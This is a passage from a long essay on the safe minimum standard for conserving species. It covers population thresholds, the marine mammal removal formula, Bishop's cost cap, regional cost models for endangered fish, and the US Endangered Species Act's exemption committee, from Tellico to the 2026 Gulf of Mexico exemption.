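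Policymakers have adopted the lower genetic figure. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, adopted an indicator of the proportion of a species' populations that have an effective size above 500. Countries are due to try to report it in 2026 and 2029, and the guidelines advise them to cover at least 100 species. Most will have to estimate effective size from head counts or even from the area a population occupies. Mergeay and colleagues think this is often good enough, because countries need only judge whether a population's effective size is above or below 500.

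Biologists still cite both sets of figures. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* reports that estimates of the long-term minimum once ranged from 500 to 5,000 and have settled between 500 and 1,000. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* (2026) puts the effective size of Swedish Mountain cattle at around 130, which is above the short-term minimum under either rule but below both long-term minimums. The choice of rule would matter for a breed with an effective size of 75, which would be safe in the short term under the old rule but in danger under the new one.

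The newer dispute is over what any threshold for effective size leaves out. Allendorf and colleagues, in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, show that effective size does not predict how many different versions of each gene a population keeps. A fish stock could fall by more than 90 per cent, lose many rare versions, and still have an effective size above 500. Hoban, Forester and colleagues, who helped to develop the indicator, accept the criticism in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* (2026). They defend 500 as a workable signal for policymakers and recommend reporting large declines in head count alongside it. Used this way, 500 helps a country decide which populations need attention, but it does not guarantee that any of them will survive.

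### A limit that falls as uncertainty rises

United States law on marine mammals takes a different approach. It limits how many animals people may kill, through a formula with a margin of safety built into each part. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, a stock's potential biological removal is the largest number of animals that people can remove, on top of natural deaths, while still letting the stock reach or stay at a healthy abundance. The formula is

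potential biological removal = N × ½R × F

where N is a minimum estimate of the population, R is its maximum yearly growth rate and F is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1, which is lower for stocks in more danger.

The Florida manatee, a slow-breeding mammal that often dies in collisions with boats, can show how the formula works. The figures here are invented. Suppose two aerial surveys both give a best estimate of 8,000 manatees, but one has a standard error of 10 per cent and the other 50 per cent. Agencies commonly take N as the number that the true population has an 80 per cent chance of exceeding. With R at 6 per cent, the results are as follows.

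| Survey | Best estimate | Minimum estimate, N | Limit on deaths if F is 0.5 | Limit on deaths if F is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 8,000 | 7,350 | 110 | 22 |
| Rough | 8,000 | 5,400 | 81 | 16 |

The poorer survey lowers the limit from 110 deaths a year to 81, although the best estimate is the same. If biologists were also unsure of the growth rate and used a cautious 4 per cent, the limit would fall to 54. Under this formula, greater uncertainty gives manatees more protection, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for a better survey.

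A simple model of growth shows why the formula uses half of R. Suppose a population grows at the full rate R when it is very small and more slowly as it fills its habitat, until growth stops at the largest number the habitat can support. At half that maximum, the population grows at half of R, so if people remove that share every year, it settles there. With F at 0.5, the share removed is a quarter of R and the population settles at three quarters of its maximum. With F at 0.1, it settles at 95 per cent.

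The recovery factor, F, also protects against mistakes. If N were twice the true population and F were 1, people would remove animals as fast as the population could grow, and it would decline toward extinction. With F at 0.5, the same mistake would still leave the population at half its maximum.

So the formula gives a useful limit without locating the critical zone, because its target population is far above that zone. But the underlying model has no critical zone. A population in the model grows fastest, in proportion to its size, when it is smallest. Tremblay describes the opposite case, in which animals in a small population struggle to find mates and lose genetic variation, so growth weakens as numbers fall. For such a population, the margin is smaller than the formula implies. The formula also corrects only for measured errors. If observers consistently counted the same manatees twice,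 the survey could look precise, but the limit would be too high.

### Practices and conditions

Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred to define the floor by practices and conditions, which avoids much of the argument over numbers. One such condition is his dissolved-oxygen standard for rivers. Fish need dissolved oxygen, and decaying sewage uses it up. An official who set the floor by fish numbers would have to count the fish, model their survival and decide how many were enough. With an oxygen standard, he needs a meter and the level healthy fish require, which biologists can test. If the reading falls below the standard, he can act the same day, years before a fish count would show a decline.

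Minimum stream flows work the same way. A water authority may let farmers and towns draw from a river only while a set amount remains in the channel. Margolis and Nævdal name minimum flow and purity requirements as cases where governments already apply the safe minimum standard. They also mention acid rain, where the risk of mass deaths rises rapidly once the water's pH falls below 4.5. A government that kept its lakes somewhat above that pH would have a floor with a margin, though Margolis and Nævdal warn that the exact threshold often differs from site to site.

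Practices are even easier to check. Seidl and Tisdell cite the anthropologist James Acheson and the marine scientist James Wilson, who found in 1996 that traditional fishing and farming communities tend to regulate how people use a resource rather than how much they take. Villagers can see whether someone is fishing on the spawning ground in spring, but they can't easily weigh every catch.

Both kinds of standard can be met while the population still declines. A river can have plenty of oxygen and still lose its fish to a pesticide or a new dam. If the number of boats doubles, the total catch may rise past what the stock can sustain even if every crew respects the closed season. Someone therefore still has to count fish from time to time to check whether the condition or practice is working. The count can be rough because it only has to detect a decline, not prove that the stock is above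 an exact number.

### Can anyone know enough to apply the rule?

In 1993 Hohl and Tisdell argued that the floor cannot be known well enough to make the rule usable. Seidl and Tisdell report that Hohl and Tisdell distinguished genetic, demographic, environmental and natural sources of uncertainty, which only a separate study of each population could remove.

The American economist Robert Berrens replied that cost-benefit analysis requires even more knowledge than the standard does, and the marsh example supports him. To apply the safe minimum standard, officials need a floor, a forecast of whether drainage would take the flock below it, and the cost of preventing that. To calculate an expected loss, they need the chance that drainage would cause extinction, which requires the same biological knowledge as the floor, and the value of the bird to everyone who will ever care about it. If the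 biology is too uncertain for applying the standard, it is also too uncertain for calculating an expected loss.

This answers economists who would use Hohl and Tisdell's point to defend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't show that the floor is known well enough. Setting a floor may require less knowledge than cost-benefit analysis and still require more than anyone has. Cost-benefit analysis also handles imprecise biology better in one respect, because an analyst can work with a range of probabilities and may find that the answer is the same across all of it. A floor separates what is allowed from what is not, so an error about its position can reverse the decision. An official with 2,000 grizzly bears would have five times as many as he needed if he trusted the lowest of the nine estimates, but less than a twentieth of what he needed if he trusted the highest.

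The objection therefore succeeds against a floor based on one head count for a poorly studied species. It is much weaker against an oxygen standard or a limit on manatee deaths, which officials can apply without knowing the smallest viable population. Even these require someone to judge how much risk is acceptable, since no amount of biological knowledge can establish that F should be 0.5 and not 0.3.

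If the choice is left vague, officials may set the floor no higher than the population that remains, which leaves no safety margin. The National Academies cite a survey of recovery plans for American species in which 15 of the 54 species with population data had recovery goals at or below the number alive when officials wrote the plan.

### What a margin buys

Suppose biologists think the threshold below which the marsh birds cannot recover is equally likely to lie anywhere between 300 and 900. With a floor of 600, there is a 50% chance that the flock could fall below the threshold while still meeting the standard. That chance drops to 25% with a floor of 750 and to zero with a floor of 900. However, a floor of 900 guarantees safety only if the true threshold is below 900, and the estimated range is based on the same incomplete knowledge that made a margin necessary. Seidl and Tisdell add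 that environmental change and fragmented habitats make outcomes less predictable, so a margin that was adequate when officials set it may become too small.

A floor can also change how people behave. Margolis and Nævdal point out that a limit becomes a bright line for those who must obey it, even if the underlying risk has no such line. A landowner who learns that the floor is 900 may think he is free to lose the other 100 birds. If every drainage scheme reduces the flock to the floor, the flock will spend most of its time at the edge of the critical zone, where one bad winter can push it in.

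A head count also doesn't show whether a population can replace itself. Tremblay describes populations in which adults survive and still produce eggs or seeds but no young become established. Such a population might stay above its floor for decades while already heading toward extinction. A standard that also required a minimum number of young birds to fledge each year would expose the problem much sooner.

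When a population is declining steadily, a safety margin only adds time to respond, and not much. A population that shrinks by 10 per cent a year halves in less than seven years, so doubling the floor from 5,000 to 10,000 would give officials less than seven more years to find and remove the cause.

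## What cost is intolerable, and who decides?

The cost cap determines when officials may give up a floor they have set, but Bishop never put a figure on "unacceptably large" costs. Bishop and Scott concede that many people find the result confusing or unsatisfactory. Without a figure, almost any cost is open to dispute between a developer who calls it intolerable and a conservationist who calls it bearable.

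### The price of the condor

Bishop's test case was the California condor, a vulture. People had shot many of the birds, and farms and towns had displaced the herds whose carcasses the condors ate. The last major nesting area was on land that looked promising for oil and gas, and Bishop thought drilling there would almost certainly wipe out the species. He set out the cost of preventing drilling in three steps.

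1. Estimate what society would gain by developing the condor's range, after paying for extraction and construction. He put this at about $3 million a year, most of it from oil.
2. Estimate the measurable benefits of preservation, such as recreation on the undeveloped land, and subtract the direct costs of looking after the birds.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference is the measurable social cost of the safe minimum standard.

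Bishop did not work out the second figure, but for illustration he supposed that the final difference was $1 million, which would make the net benefits of preservation $2 million. These included benefits beyond condor watching. Backpackers used the same land, biologists could study black bears there with little human disturbance, and two small watersheds had escaped most of the pollution found in other Southern Californian streams.

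Bishop thought $3 million was probably too high even before he subtracted anything. A later government could still drill for the oil, so society would lose only what the delay cost. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and a barrel earns $10 today. If it still earns $10 next year, waiting costs about 50 cents, but if it earns $10.50, waiting costs nothing. Bishop's estimate assumed a constant price of around $10 a barrel, although oil prices had recently been rising.

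Bishop compared the sum with American spending on chewing gum, of which it was perhaps 1 per cent. It was also around 1 per cent of spending on cat litter. He called this a small sacrifice but insisted that whether to make it was "inherently a social decision".

The comparison with chewing gum shows only that the country could easily afford the condor. Bishop didn't claim it also showed that the condor was worth the money.

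Leaving the land alone was not enough. In 1987 biologists captured the last wild condor, which put the whole species, 27 birds, in captivity. Releases began in 1992, and there are now more than 500 condors in zoos and in the wild. Bishop's plan had included artificial feeding and further research, but not decades of captive breeding.

He concluded that the social cost was clearly below $3 million, but that is true only if the measurable benefits exceed the direct costs of looking after the birds. If a breeding programme cost $4 million a year, for example, and recreation was worth $2 million, the social cost would be 3 + 4 − 2, or $5 million. That would still be less than 2 per cent of the chewing gum bill, so the condor would remain affordable. But the cost of meeting a safe minimum standard can rise after a society has agreed to pay it, and officials who check the cost only once will miss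 the increase.

### A benchmark for regional losses

Few economists have applied the cost cap to real decisions. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998) did so in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, for endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers of the American Southwest. They argued that the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act is consistent with the standard, and that models of the whole regional economy can be used to investigate whether the costs are excessive. *The Endangered Species Act and Critical Habitat Designation* (Watts, Noonan and colleagues, 1997), which Brookshire also co-wrote, explains the models.

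The four endangered fish of the Colorado River need high spring flows to breed, but dams hold back the spring water for farms, cities and power stations. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to designate critical habitat, meaning the areas essential to the fishes' recovery. It could leave out a stretch of river if the benefits of leaving it out outweighed those of including it, unless the omission would cause an extinction. Economists estimated the cost of designation in three steps.

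1. Biologists worked out which flows and backwaters the fish needed, and the economists translated these needs into changes in how people would use the river.
2. The economists estimated the direct losses and gains. They showed rafting and fishing outfitters charts of weekly flows before and after the change and asked which weeks of business they would lose. For farmers, they calculated how many crops the lost irrigation water would have grown.
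3. They put these direct effects into models of the regional economy to find the knock-on effects.

The main models were input-output models, which assume that each industry needs fixed amounts of various industries' products, including its own, for every dollar's worth it makes. In the simplest case, if one industry uses 20 cents' worth of its own product for every dollar's worth it makes, it must produce 10/(1 − 0.2), or $12.5 million, to sell $10 million to customers. Losing those sales therefore reduces its output by $12.5 million. The Colorado models made the same calculation for 20 industries at once, in each of seven states and in the basin as a whole. The economists also built a second type of model, in which prices can change and firms can adjust to them.

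| State | Change in yearly output ($ million, 1991 prices) | Share of the economy | Change in jobs by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | +16.8 | 0.0013% | +1,162 |
| Nevada | +7.0 | 0.0148% | +209 |
| Wyoming | −0.4 | 0.0020% | −5 |
| Colorado | −0.8 | 0.0006% | −56 |
| Arizona | −1.0 | 0.0008% | −26 |
| Utah | −3.6 | 0.0060% | −74 |
| New Mexico | −12.3 | 0.0279% | −613 |
| Whole basin, modelled separately | +6.5 | 0.0003% | +393 |

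The Service judged whether such losses were excessive by comparing them with the economy's normal fluctuations. In its final rule (Federal Register, 1994), it noted that yearly growth in the national economy varied between −2.2 and 6.2 per cent from 1959 to 1991. It reasoned that an economy can absorb changes within its usual range, and it chose a cautious threshold of 1 per cent. The Service would consider excluding an area if designation moved a state's output or employment from the projected level by more than that. New Mexico's loss was about one thirty-sixth of the threshold, and the Service excluded nothing on economic grounds.

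This benchmark suits Bishop's rule because it requires no estimate of what the fish are worth. However, a change in output is a poor measure of cost. Releasing more water in spring makes the dams less useful for generating power, so the region would have to build 121 megawatts of new capacity. An input-output model counts that construction as extra output, although it only replaces what the dams used to supply. Watts and colleagues tested how much this matters with their second type of model, in which regional product rose by 0.0009 per cent if builders would otherwise have been idle and fell by 0.0008 per cent if the work drew them away from other projects. They admit that neither the data nor the models are precise enough to distinguish such figures from zero.

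The analysts also attributed only 10 per cent of the combined effect to critical habitat. They attributed the rest to the government's earlier decision to list the fish as endangered, because most of the recovery plans were complete or under way before the habitat was designated. The full cost of protecting the fish is therefore about ten times the reported figures. For New Mexico, that is a loss of roughly 0.28 per cent of its economy, still well below the threshold.

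The comparison with normal fluctuations is more doubtful, because an economy may cope easily with a bad year and still suffer from a permanent loss of the same size. A state that loses 1 per cent of its output in a recession usually makes up the loss within a few years, but a farm that gives up water for the fish goes without it for as long as the fish need it.

The Service also set its threshold after it had seen the projected losses. On 12 November 1993 it released the draft economic analysis and asked the public to suggest criteria for deciding whether an impact was significant. With losses this small, almost any threshold would have led to the same decision. In a closer case, an agency that already knows the losses could choose the threshold that produces the decision it wants.

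### The cheapest way to keep the floor

The cost of protecting two endangered fish in the Virgin River, the woundfin and the Virgin River chub, depended heavily on the method. The river runs through one of the fastest-growing parts of the United States, where towns and the fish compete for water that farmers now use. In one scenario, water authorities build planned reservoirs earlier and farmers retire land sooner, and the region loses output worth $59.8 million in present value between 1995 and 2040. In the other, households and businesses save water with measures such as low-flow showers and drought-tolerant gardens, and the loss is $20.9 million.

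The second scenario requires a large but not extreme change in habits. Residents of the St George area in Utah were each using 465 gallons of water a day, and the scenario reduces this to about 260, which was close to Phoenix's figure. A government that considered only the reservoirs would overstate the cost of keeping the fish almost threefold. Ciriacy-Wantrup's demand for the cheapest effective method therefore also matters when applying the cap.

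Bishop saw similar reasoning in a 1973 article on nuclear power by the economist Allen Kneese. Kneese thought the extra cost of generating electricity from coal instead was too small to justify accepting the risk from long-lived radioactive waste. Coal has since turned out to cause lasting damage through the climate, so an alternative that looks cheap may replace one irreversible loss with another.

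### When many small costs add up

Another economist, Paul O'Connell, objected to Bishop in 1972 that a country that can easily afford to save one species may not be able to afford to save a thousand at the same cost per species. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive because it nested on land that might contain oil, and that most species would cost much less to save.

Whether the total cost is tolerable depends on the cost per species. In 1977 the federal government listed 188 kinds of American mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and the Smithsonian Institution estimated that 2,000 American plants faced extinction. Protecting them all at $3 million each per year would have cost about $6.6 billion a year, more than 20 times what Americans spent on chewing gum. At $100,000 each, it would have cost $219 million, less than they spent on gum.

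A cost threshold for each decision doesn't limit the total cost. If New Mexico lost 0.028 per cent of its output to each of 100 designations, it would lose 2.8 per cent altogether, even though each loss would be well below the 1 per cent threshold. A government that wants to limit the total burden has to add up the costs of all its safe minimum standards.

Adding up separate cost estimates for each species can overstate the total, because one place can serve several species. The critical habitat of the four Colorado fish comes to 5,736 kilometres of river if each species is measured separately, but the designation covered only 3,188 kilometres because the ranges overlap. For a similar reason, Bishop wanted economists to study the cost of a network that would preserve an example of each major ecosystem.

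Even when species share habitat, the total cost of protecting them may exceed what a society will pay. The rule doesn't specify which floor to abandon first. Giving up the most expensive species would save the largest number with the money available, but it might sacrifice a species on which many others depend. Officials would need to rank species by importance, which requires some of the valuation that the standard was meant to avoid.

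### Local losses and compensation

In the Colorado study, New Mexico lost $12.3 million a year, but the regional total doesn't show this loss because the basin as a whole gained slightly. Much of the loss arose because critical habitat on the San Juan River could prevent the Navajo Tribe from expanding an irrigation project near Farmington. The water would then flow downstream into Lake Powell, and under the model's assumptions, most of it would eventually benefit California's farmers.

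Whether a cost counts as intolerable also depends on the size of the area over which it is measured. A loss of $12.3 million is negligible for New Mexico, but it would be 6 per cent of the output of a district that produces $200 million a year. Based on the published percentages, a 1 per cent threshold allows a loss of about $440 million a year in New Mexico and roughly $13 billion in California before the Service would consider an exclusion. A small valley in a large state could therefore lose its whole economy without the loss coming close to the threshold.

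Berrens, McKee and Farmer, in *Incorporating distributional considerations in the safe minimum standard approach*, argue that a government deciding whether a cost is intolerable must consider who bears it. They illustrate how it might do so with two cases under the Endangered Species Act. Their argument is convincing because a cost has to be intolerable to somebody, and including people who pay nothing in an average doesn't make the cost easier for those who pay.

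One response, in line with Hampicke's argument, is to keep the floor and compensate the losers. In the Colorado model, California could make up New Mexico's lost output from its own gain and still be about $4.5 million a year better off. These figures are changes in output, not profit, so they don't show how much anyone should pay. They suggest that the region could afford compensation, but that helps the Navajo farmers only if someone pays it.

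Compensation also affects how the cap should be set. If national taxpayers pay, officials can reasonably compare the cost with national spending, as Bishop did with chewing gum. If local people pay, the relevant comparison is with local incomes, because a floor that would ruin a village may cost the country almost nothing.

Compensation has limits. Landowners may exaggerate their development plans to get larger payments, and money may not replace what some people lose. A community that wants to farm its own land for generations may not see a yearly cheque as equivalent. Where money can't make up for the loss, officials have to weigh that loss directly when they decide whether to keep the minimum standard.

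### Gross disproportion

Courts have faced a similar problem with safety at work. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner in an unsupported part of a mine roadway. It held that an employer must take a precaution unless the employer can prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Like the cost cap, this test requires people to pay somewhat more for safety than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Suppose a government treats a cost as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the expected benefit. If a plant has a 2 per cent chance of holding a cure worth $300 million, the expected benefit of saving it is $6 million. Cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to that amount, and the disproportion test would require spending up to $18 million.

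The test works reasonably well in mines because accident records give a rough idea of the risk. It is much harder to apply to a species whose value nobody can estimate. If the chance of a cure were one in 10,000 instead of one in 50, the limit would fall from $18 million to $90,000, and no one may know which is closer to the truth.

Gross disproportion also differs from Bishop's test because it compares the cost with the benefit, not with what people can afford. Saving a fishery might be worth far more than it costs, yet a poor village might be unable to pay, so the cost would be intolerable without being disproportionate. A rich country can easily afford to save an obscure snail, but the disproportion test could still allow its loss, as Krutilla and Fisher's advice would, while Bishop's cap would not.

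### An extraordinary decision process

In 1995, Randall and Farmer proposed an "extraordinary decision process" instead of a dollar limit. Bishop and Scott quote them as saying that the standard would not automatically override everything else but "would trigger a serious and searching decision process before it could be relaxed". A routine permit could not authorise an extinction, however profitable the project. The nearest equivalent in American law is the Endangered Species Committee, a cabinet-level body that can grant exemptions.

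A process suits a question that measurement cannot settle, and it allows people to consider circumstances that no formula anticipated.

But whether the result is fair depends on who takes part. The people who would pay for a minimum standard are alive, often well organised and able to describe their losses in detail, while most of those who would benefit may not yet be born. A committee that hears mainly from those who would pay will find many costs intolerable. Someone therefore has to represent those who would benefit, and the committee should have to publish its reasons so that others can challenge them.

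Outsiders also need a way to force the process to start. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the razorback sucker, one of the Colorado fish, in 1991 without designating its critical habitat. Conservation groups sued, and in October 1992 a federal court ruled that the Service had violated the Act. The Service then completed the economic analysis and decided on exclusions under the court's supervision. Without the lawsuit, it might never have considered whether the cost was excessive.

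### Can anyone fix the cap in advance?

A fixed dollar cap would work badly because three million dollars a year is trivial for the United States but could be a heavy burden for a small island state. A percentage cap adjusts for the size of the economy, but someone still has to choose whether that means the economy of the village, the state or the country. Neither cap reflects what is at stake, although people might reasonably sacrifice more for the fishery that feeds them than for a snail.

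If society decides what cost is intolerable only when a crisis arrives, nobody can tell beforehand how high the conservation floor must be to prevent the crisis. In Farmer and Randall's model of a renewable resource, a society that tolerates less sacrifice has to start conserving sooner. The people who set the floor therefore need at least a rough idea of how much sacrifice the society will tolerate.

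The most workable arrangement fixes part of the cap in advance and leaves the rest to a fair process. A government could set a low threshold and treat any cost below it as tolerable, so that cases like the Colorado fish never reach a committee. It could also decide how to calculate costs before anyone knows the results. Officials would have to base the estimate on the cheapest effective method, include direct spending as well as lost profits, add up the costs of all floors, and report the losses of the worst-affected places separately. Above the threshold, anyone who wanted to give up the floor would have to show that the cost was intolerable and that compensation could not make it bearable.

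The rules should also cover costs that a developer creates by going ahead too soon. Suppose draining the marsh costs $50 million and produces farmland worth $60 million. Stopping the scheme before it starts means giving up a net gain of $10 million. Once the company has spent $40 million, it can get the $60 million farmland for another $10 million, so stopping then means giving up $50 million. The cost of keeping the birds has risen fivefold, although the birds and the marsh are the same. Unless the government says in advance that it will ignore such increases, a developer can make a floor look intolerably expensive by building quickly.

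## Does United States endangered species law follow the rule?

Economists often compare the safe minimum standard with the United States Endangered Species Act of 1973. Bishop wrote about the species that the Act protects, and Berrens and his co-authors judged its legal framework consistent with the standard. This is the economists' interpretation, because the Act does not mention a safe minimum standard and Congress gave other reasons for passing the Act. According to Corn and Wyatt's *The Endangered Species Act* (2016), the Act's stated purpose is to conserve species in danger of extinction and the ecosystems on which they depend. Congress justified this purpose by the value of wild species to the nation, including their beauty and their use to science.

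### From listing to a ban

Suppose the marsh birds lived in the United States and the drainage company needed a federal permit. *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, describes the later stages of a process that would run as follows.

1. The Fish and Wildlife Service decides whether the bird is endangered, meaning in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, or threatened, meaning likely to become endangered. The National Marine Fisheries Service does the same for most sea creatures. Both must rely solely on the best available scientific and trade data, so they may not refuse to list a species because protecting it would be expensive.
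2. The Service designates critical habitat. Here costs count, as they did for the Colorado River fish, and can justify leaving out an area.
3. The company applies for its permit. If drainage may harm the birds, the agency that issues permits has to consult the Service. During formal consultation, neither the agency nor the company may commit resources irreversibly in a way that could rule out alternatives.
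4. The Service writes a biological opinion on whether the scheme is likely to jeopardise the bird's survival or damage its critical habitat. Cost plays no part in this judgement.
5. If the answer is yes, the Service looks for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a version of the scheme that serves the same purpose without jeopardising the bird. Cost counts at this point, because the alternative must be economically and technologically feasible.
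6. If the Service finds no such alternative, or the agency will not adopt one, the scheme can go ahead lawfully only with an exemption.

These steps bind federal agencies. The Act also bans anyone from "taking" an endangered animal, which includes killing, harming and capturing it. People can get a permit for taking that is incidental to an otherwise lawful activity (Baldwin 2003, *The Endangered Species Act*).

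The Act's floor is the requirement that federal agencies "insure" that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. This puts the burden on the side that wants to build, as the safe minimum standard does. But the Act doesn't define jeopardy as a particular probability of extinction within a particular period, as a viability analysis would, so two biologists could agree that drainage gives the birds a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century and still disagree about whether that is jeopardy.

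The freeze on commitments in step 3 prevents a developer from making a floor look intolerably expensive by building quickly. Congress added the freeze in 1978, after a dispute over a dam in Tennessee.

### A dam and a three-inch fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. Six years later the biologist David Etnier found an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the stretch that the reservoir would flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975, and a law student named Hiram Hill and others sued to stop the dam. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dam was almost complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on the project.

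In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt and reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost". He declined to weigh the fish against the dam because, in his view, the law gave judges no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations". Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, could not believe that Congress had intended to stop a nearly finished project.

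As the majority read it, the 1973 Act resembled Ciriacy-Wantrup's original standard, which a country should meet "under all conditions". Congress responded within five months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a federal action from the ban. Congress thus allowed exceptions to the minimum in the same year that Bishop published his cost cap.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2026), the Committee's six permanent members are the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The President usually adds a member from each affected state. The Committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it has the power to let a species die out.

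An applicant must first have consulted in good faith. The Secretary of the Interior or Commerce then holds a hearing and writes a report, and the Committee must grant the exemption if at least five members find that four conditions hold:

1. There is no reasonable and prudent alternative.
2. The action serves the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses that would conserve the species.
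3. The action matters to a whole region or to the nation.
4. Neither the agency nor the applicant broke the freeze on commitments.

The Committee must also require reasonable measures to reduce the harm, which the applicant carries out and pays for.

### How the test differs from a cost cap

None of the four conditions mentions an intolerable cost. Suppose draining the marsh would bring $60 million, no other land is suitable, and leaving it alone would bring $5 million from walkers and anglers. Keeping the birds would cost $55 million. Bishop would ask whether that was an unacceptable sacrifice, and a country as rich as the United States could easily afford it. The Committee would ask whether $60 million clearly outweighs $5 million plus whatever the birds are worth, and might well decide that it does. In such a case the statutory test is easier to meet than Bishop's cap. It is closer to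 Krutilla and Fisher's advice to give preservation the benefit of the doubt when comparing benefits.

If the company could farm other land at a feasible cost, it would fail the test's first condition, even if draining the marsh were far more profitable. The third condition can also exclude people whom a cost cap would protect. A village that would lose its only livelihood might reasonably call the cost intolerable, but a project that matters to one village may have no regional significance.

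Congress told the Committee to consider Tellico first, and in January 1979 the Committee unanimously refused the dam an exemption. Its staff had estimated that finishing the dam would cost about $7.2 million a year, including the value of the farmland under the reservoir but not the money already spent, and would bring benefits of about $6.5 million a year. Charles Schultze, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said the project was 95 per cent complete and still didn't pay. Because the estimated costs exceeded the benefits, the Committee could protect the fish without deciding what it was worth.

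On the same day, the Committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened to reduce the flow to whooping crane habitat far downstream in Nebraska. The parties had already negotiated limits on water use and a $7.5 million trust fund for the habitat, and the Committee made these conditions of the exemption. The cranes kept much of their protection and the power company got its reservoir, so the exemption didn't require giving up the safe minimum standard.

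Congress overrode the Tellico decision later that year with a clause in a spending bill that ordered the Authority to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The reservoir began to fill in November 1979. Congress had abandoned the standard even though a careful review found no intolerable cost, which is the risk Randall saw in any such commitment.

### A species that may not be one

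The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and found more populations from 1980 onwards, and the Fish and Wildlife Service removed it from the list in 2022. In *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon*, Ghezelayagh, Near and colleagues (2025) compared its anatomy and genes with those of related fish. They concluded that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter rather than a distinct species. The stargazing darter also lives in Arkansas and Missouri.

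Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, disputed the finding. Biologists disagree about how different two populations must be to count as two species, and genetic evidence alone cannot settle the question. But if the 2025 conclusion is right, flooding the river in 1979 risked a much smaller loss than the Court supposed.

The finding does not make the Court's decision unlawful in hindsight. The 1973 Act protected whole species as well as groups within a species that live in the same area and interbreed. The current Act protects "distinct population segments" of vertebrates, so an isolated eastern population could still qualify. Officials in 1975 also had to act on what biologists knew, and biologists then knew of only one population.

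The case shows that people may describe the possible outcomes badly before they decide. Neither side had considered that the fish might not be a separate species, and its defenders did not know that it lived elsewhere. Both discoveries meant that the dam threatened less than people had thought. But if protecting the fish had been a mistake, the government could have corrected it by closing the dam's gates a few years later, and on the Committee's figures the delay would have cost nothing. Nobody could have corrected the decision to flood the river if the fish had been a separate species that lived nowhere else.

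### Counting the Committee's decisions

The Committee's next decision, in 1992, concerned 44 timber sales that the Bureau of Land Management wanted to hold in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The Fish and Wildlife Service had found that the sales would jeopardise the owl. The Committee exempted 13 of them by five votes to two, the smallest majority the Act allows. Environmental groups alleged that White House staff had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, forbade such contacts, and ordered an inquiry into them. The Bureau, by then under a new president, withdrew its request.

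Published counts of the Committee's work differ because they cover different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2012) reports six attempts to get an exemption, two of which were granted. The 2017 edition adds that three of the six ended before any decision. The Committee therefore decided three cases before 2026 and has decided a fourth since.

| Year | Action | Main species at risk | Decision | Result |
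|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused | Congress ordered the dam finished |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted with conditions | Took effect |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales | Agency withdrew after a court challenge |
| 2026 | All federal oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Granted | In effect |

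The Committee has decided four cases and granted three exemptions, two of which have taken effect. KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reports three earlier meetings, but three is the number of earlier cases, and the Committee decided the two dam cases on the same day. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump's Cabinet Condemns Rice's Whale to Extinction* (2026) calls the latest exemption the first of its kind in the Act's history, which is true only in that it is the first granted on national security grounds.

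### The Gulf exemption

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Scientists estimate that about 51 remain, and according to KIOS, they warn that losing even one more could endanger future reproduction. A federal study found that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17 per cent of the population (cited in Nilsen, 2026, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*). Ships can strike the whales, and the airguns used to search for oil interfere with their navigation and communication.

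In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the Gulf oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the whale, because vessels could strike and injure or kill it. The agency also identified a reasonable and prudent alternative, which was mainly to develop technology to reduce the strikes. Environmental groups sued because they thought the agency's opinion underestimated the risks, and Louisiana and industry groups sued because they thought it overestimated them. A federal court in Louisiana found the jeopardy conclusion flawed and sent the opinion back to the agency.

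President Trump had told the Committee in January 2025 to meet at least quarterly and consider obstacles to domestic energy, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes. No company applied for an exemption. Instead, on 13 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked a previously unused clause under which the Committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for reasons of national security. The Act does not define those reasons or specify what a finding must contain.

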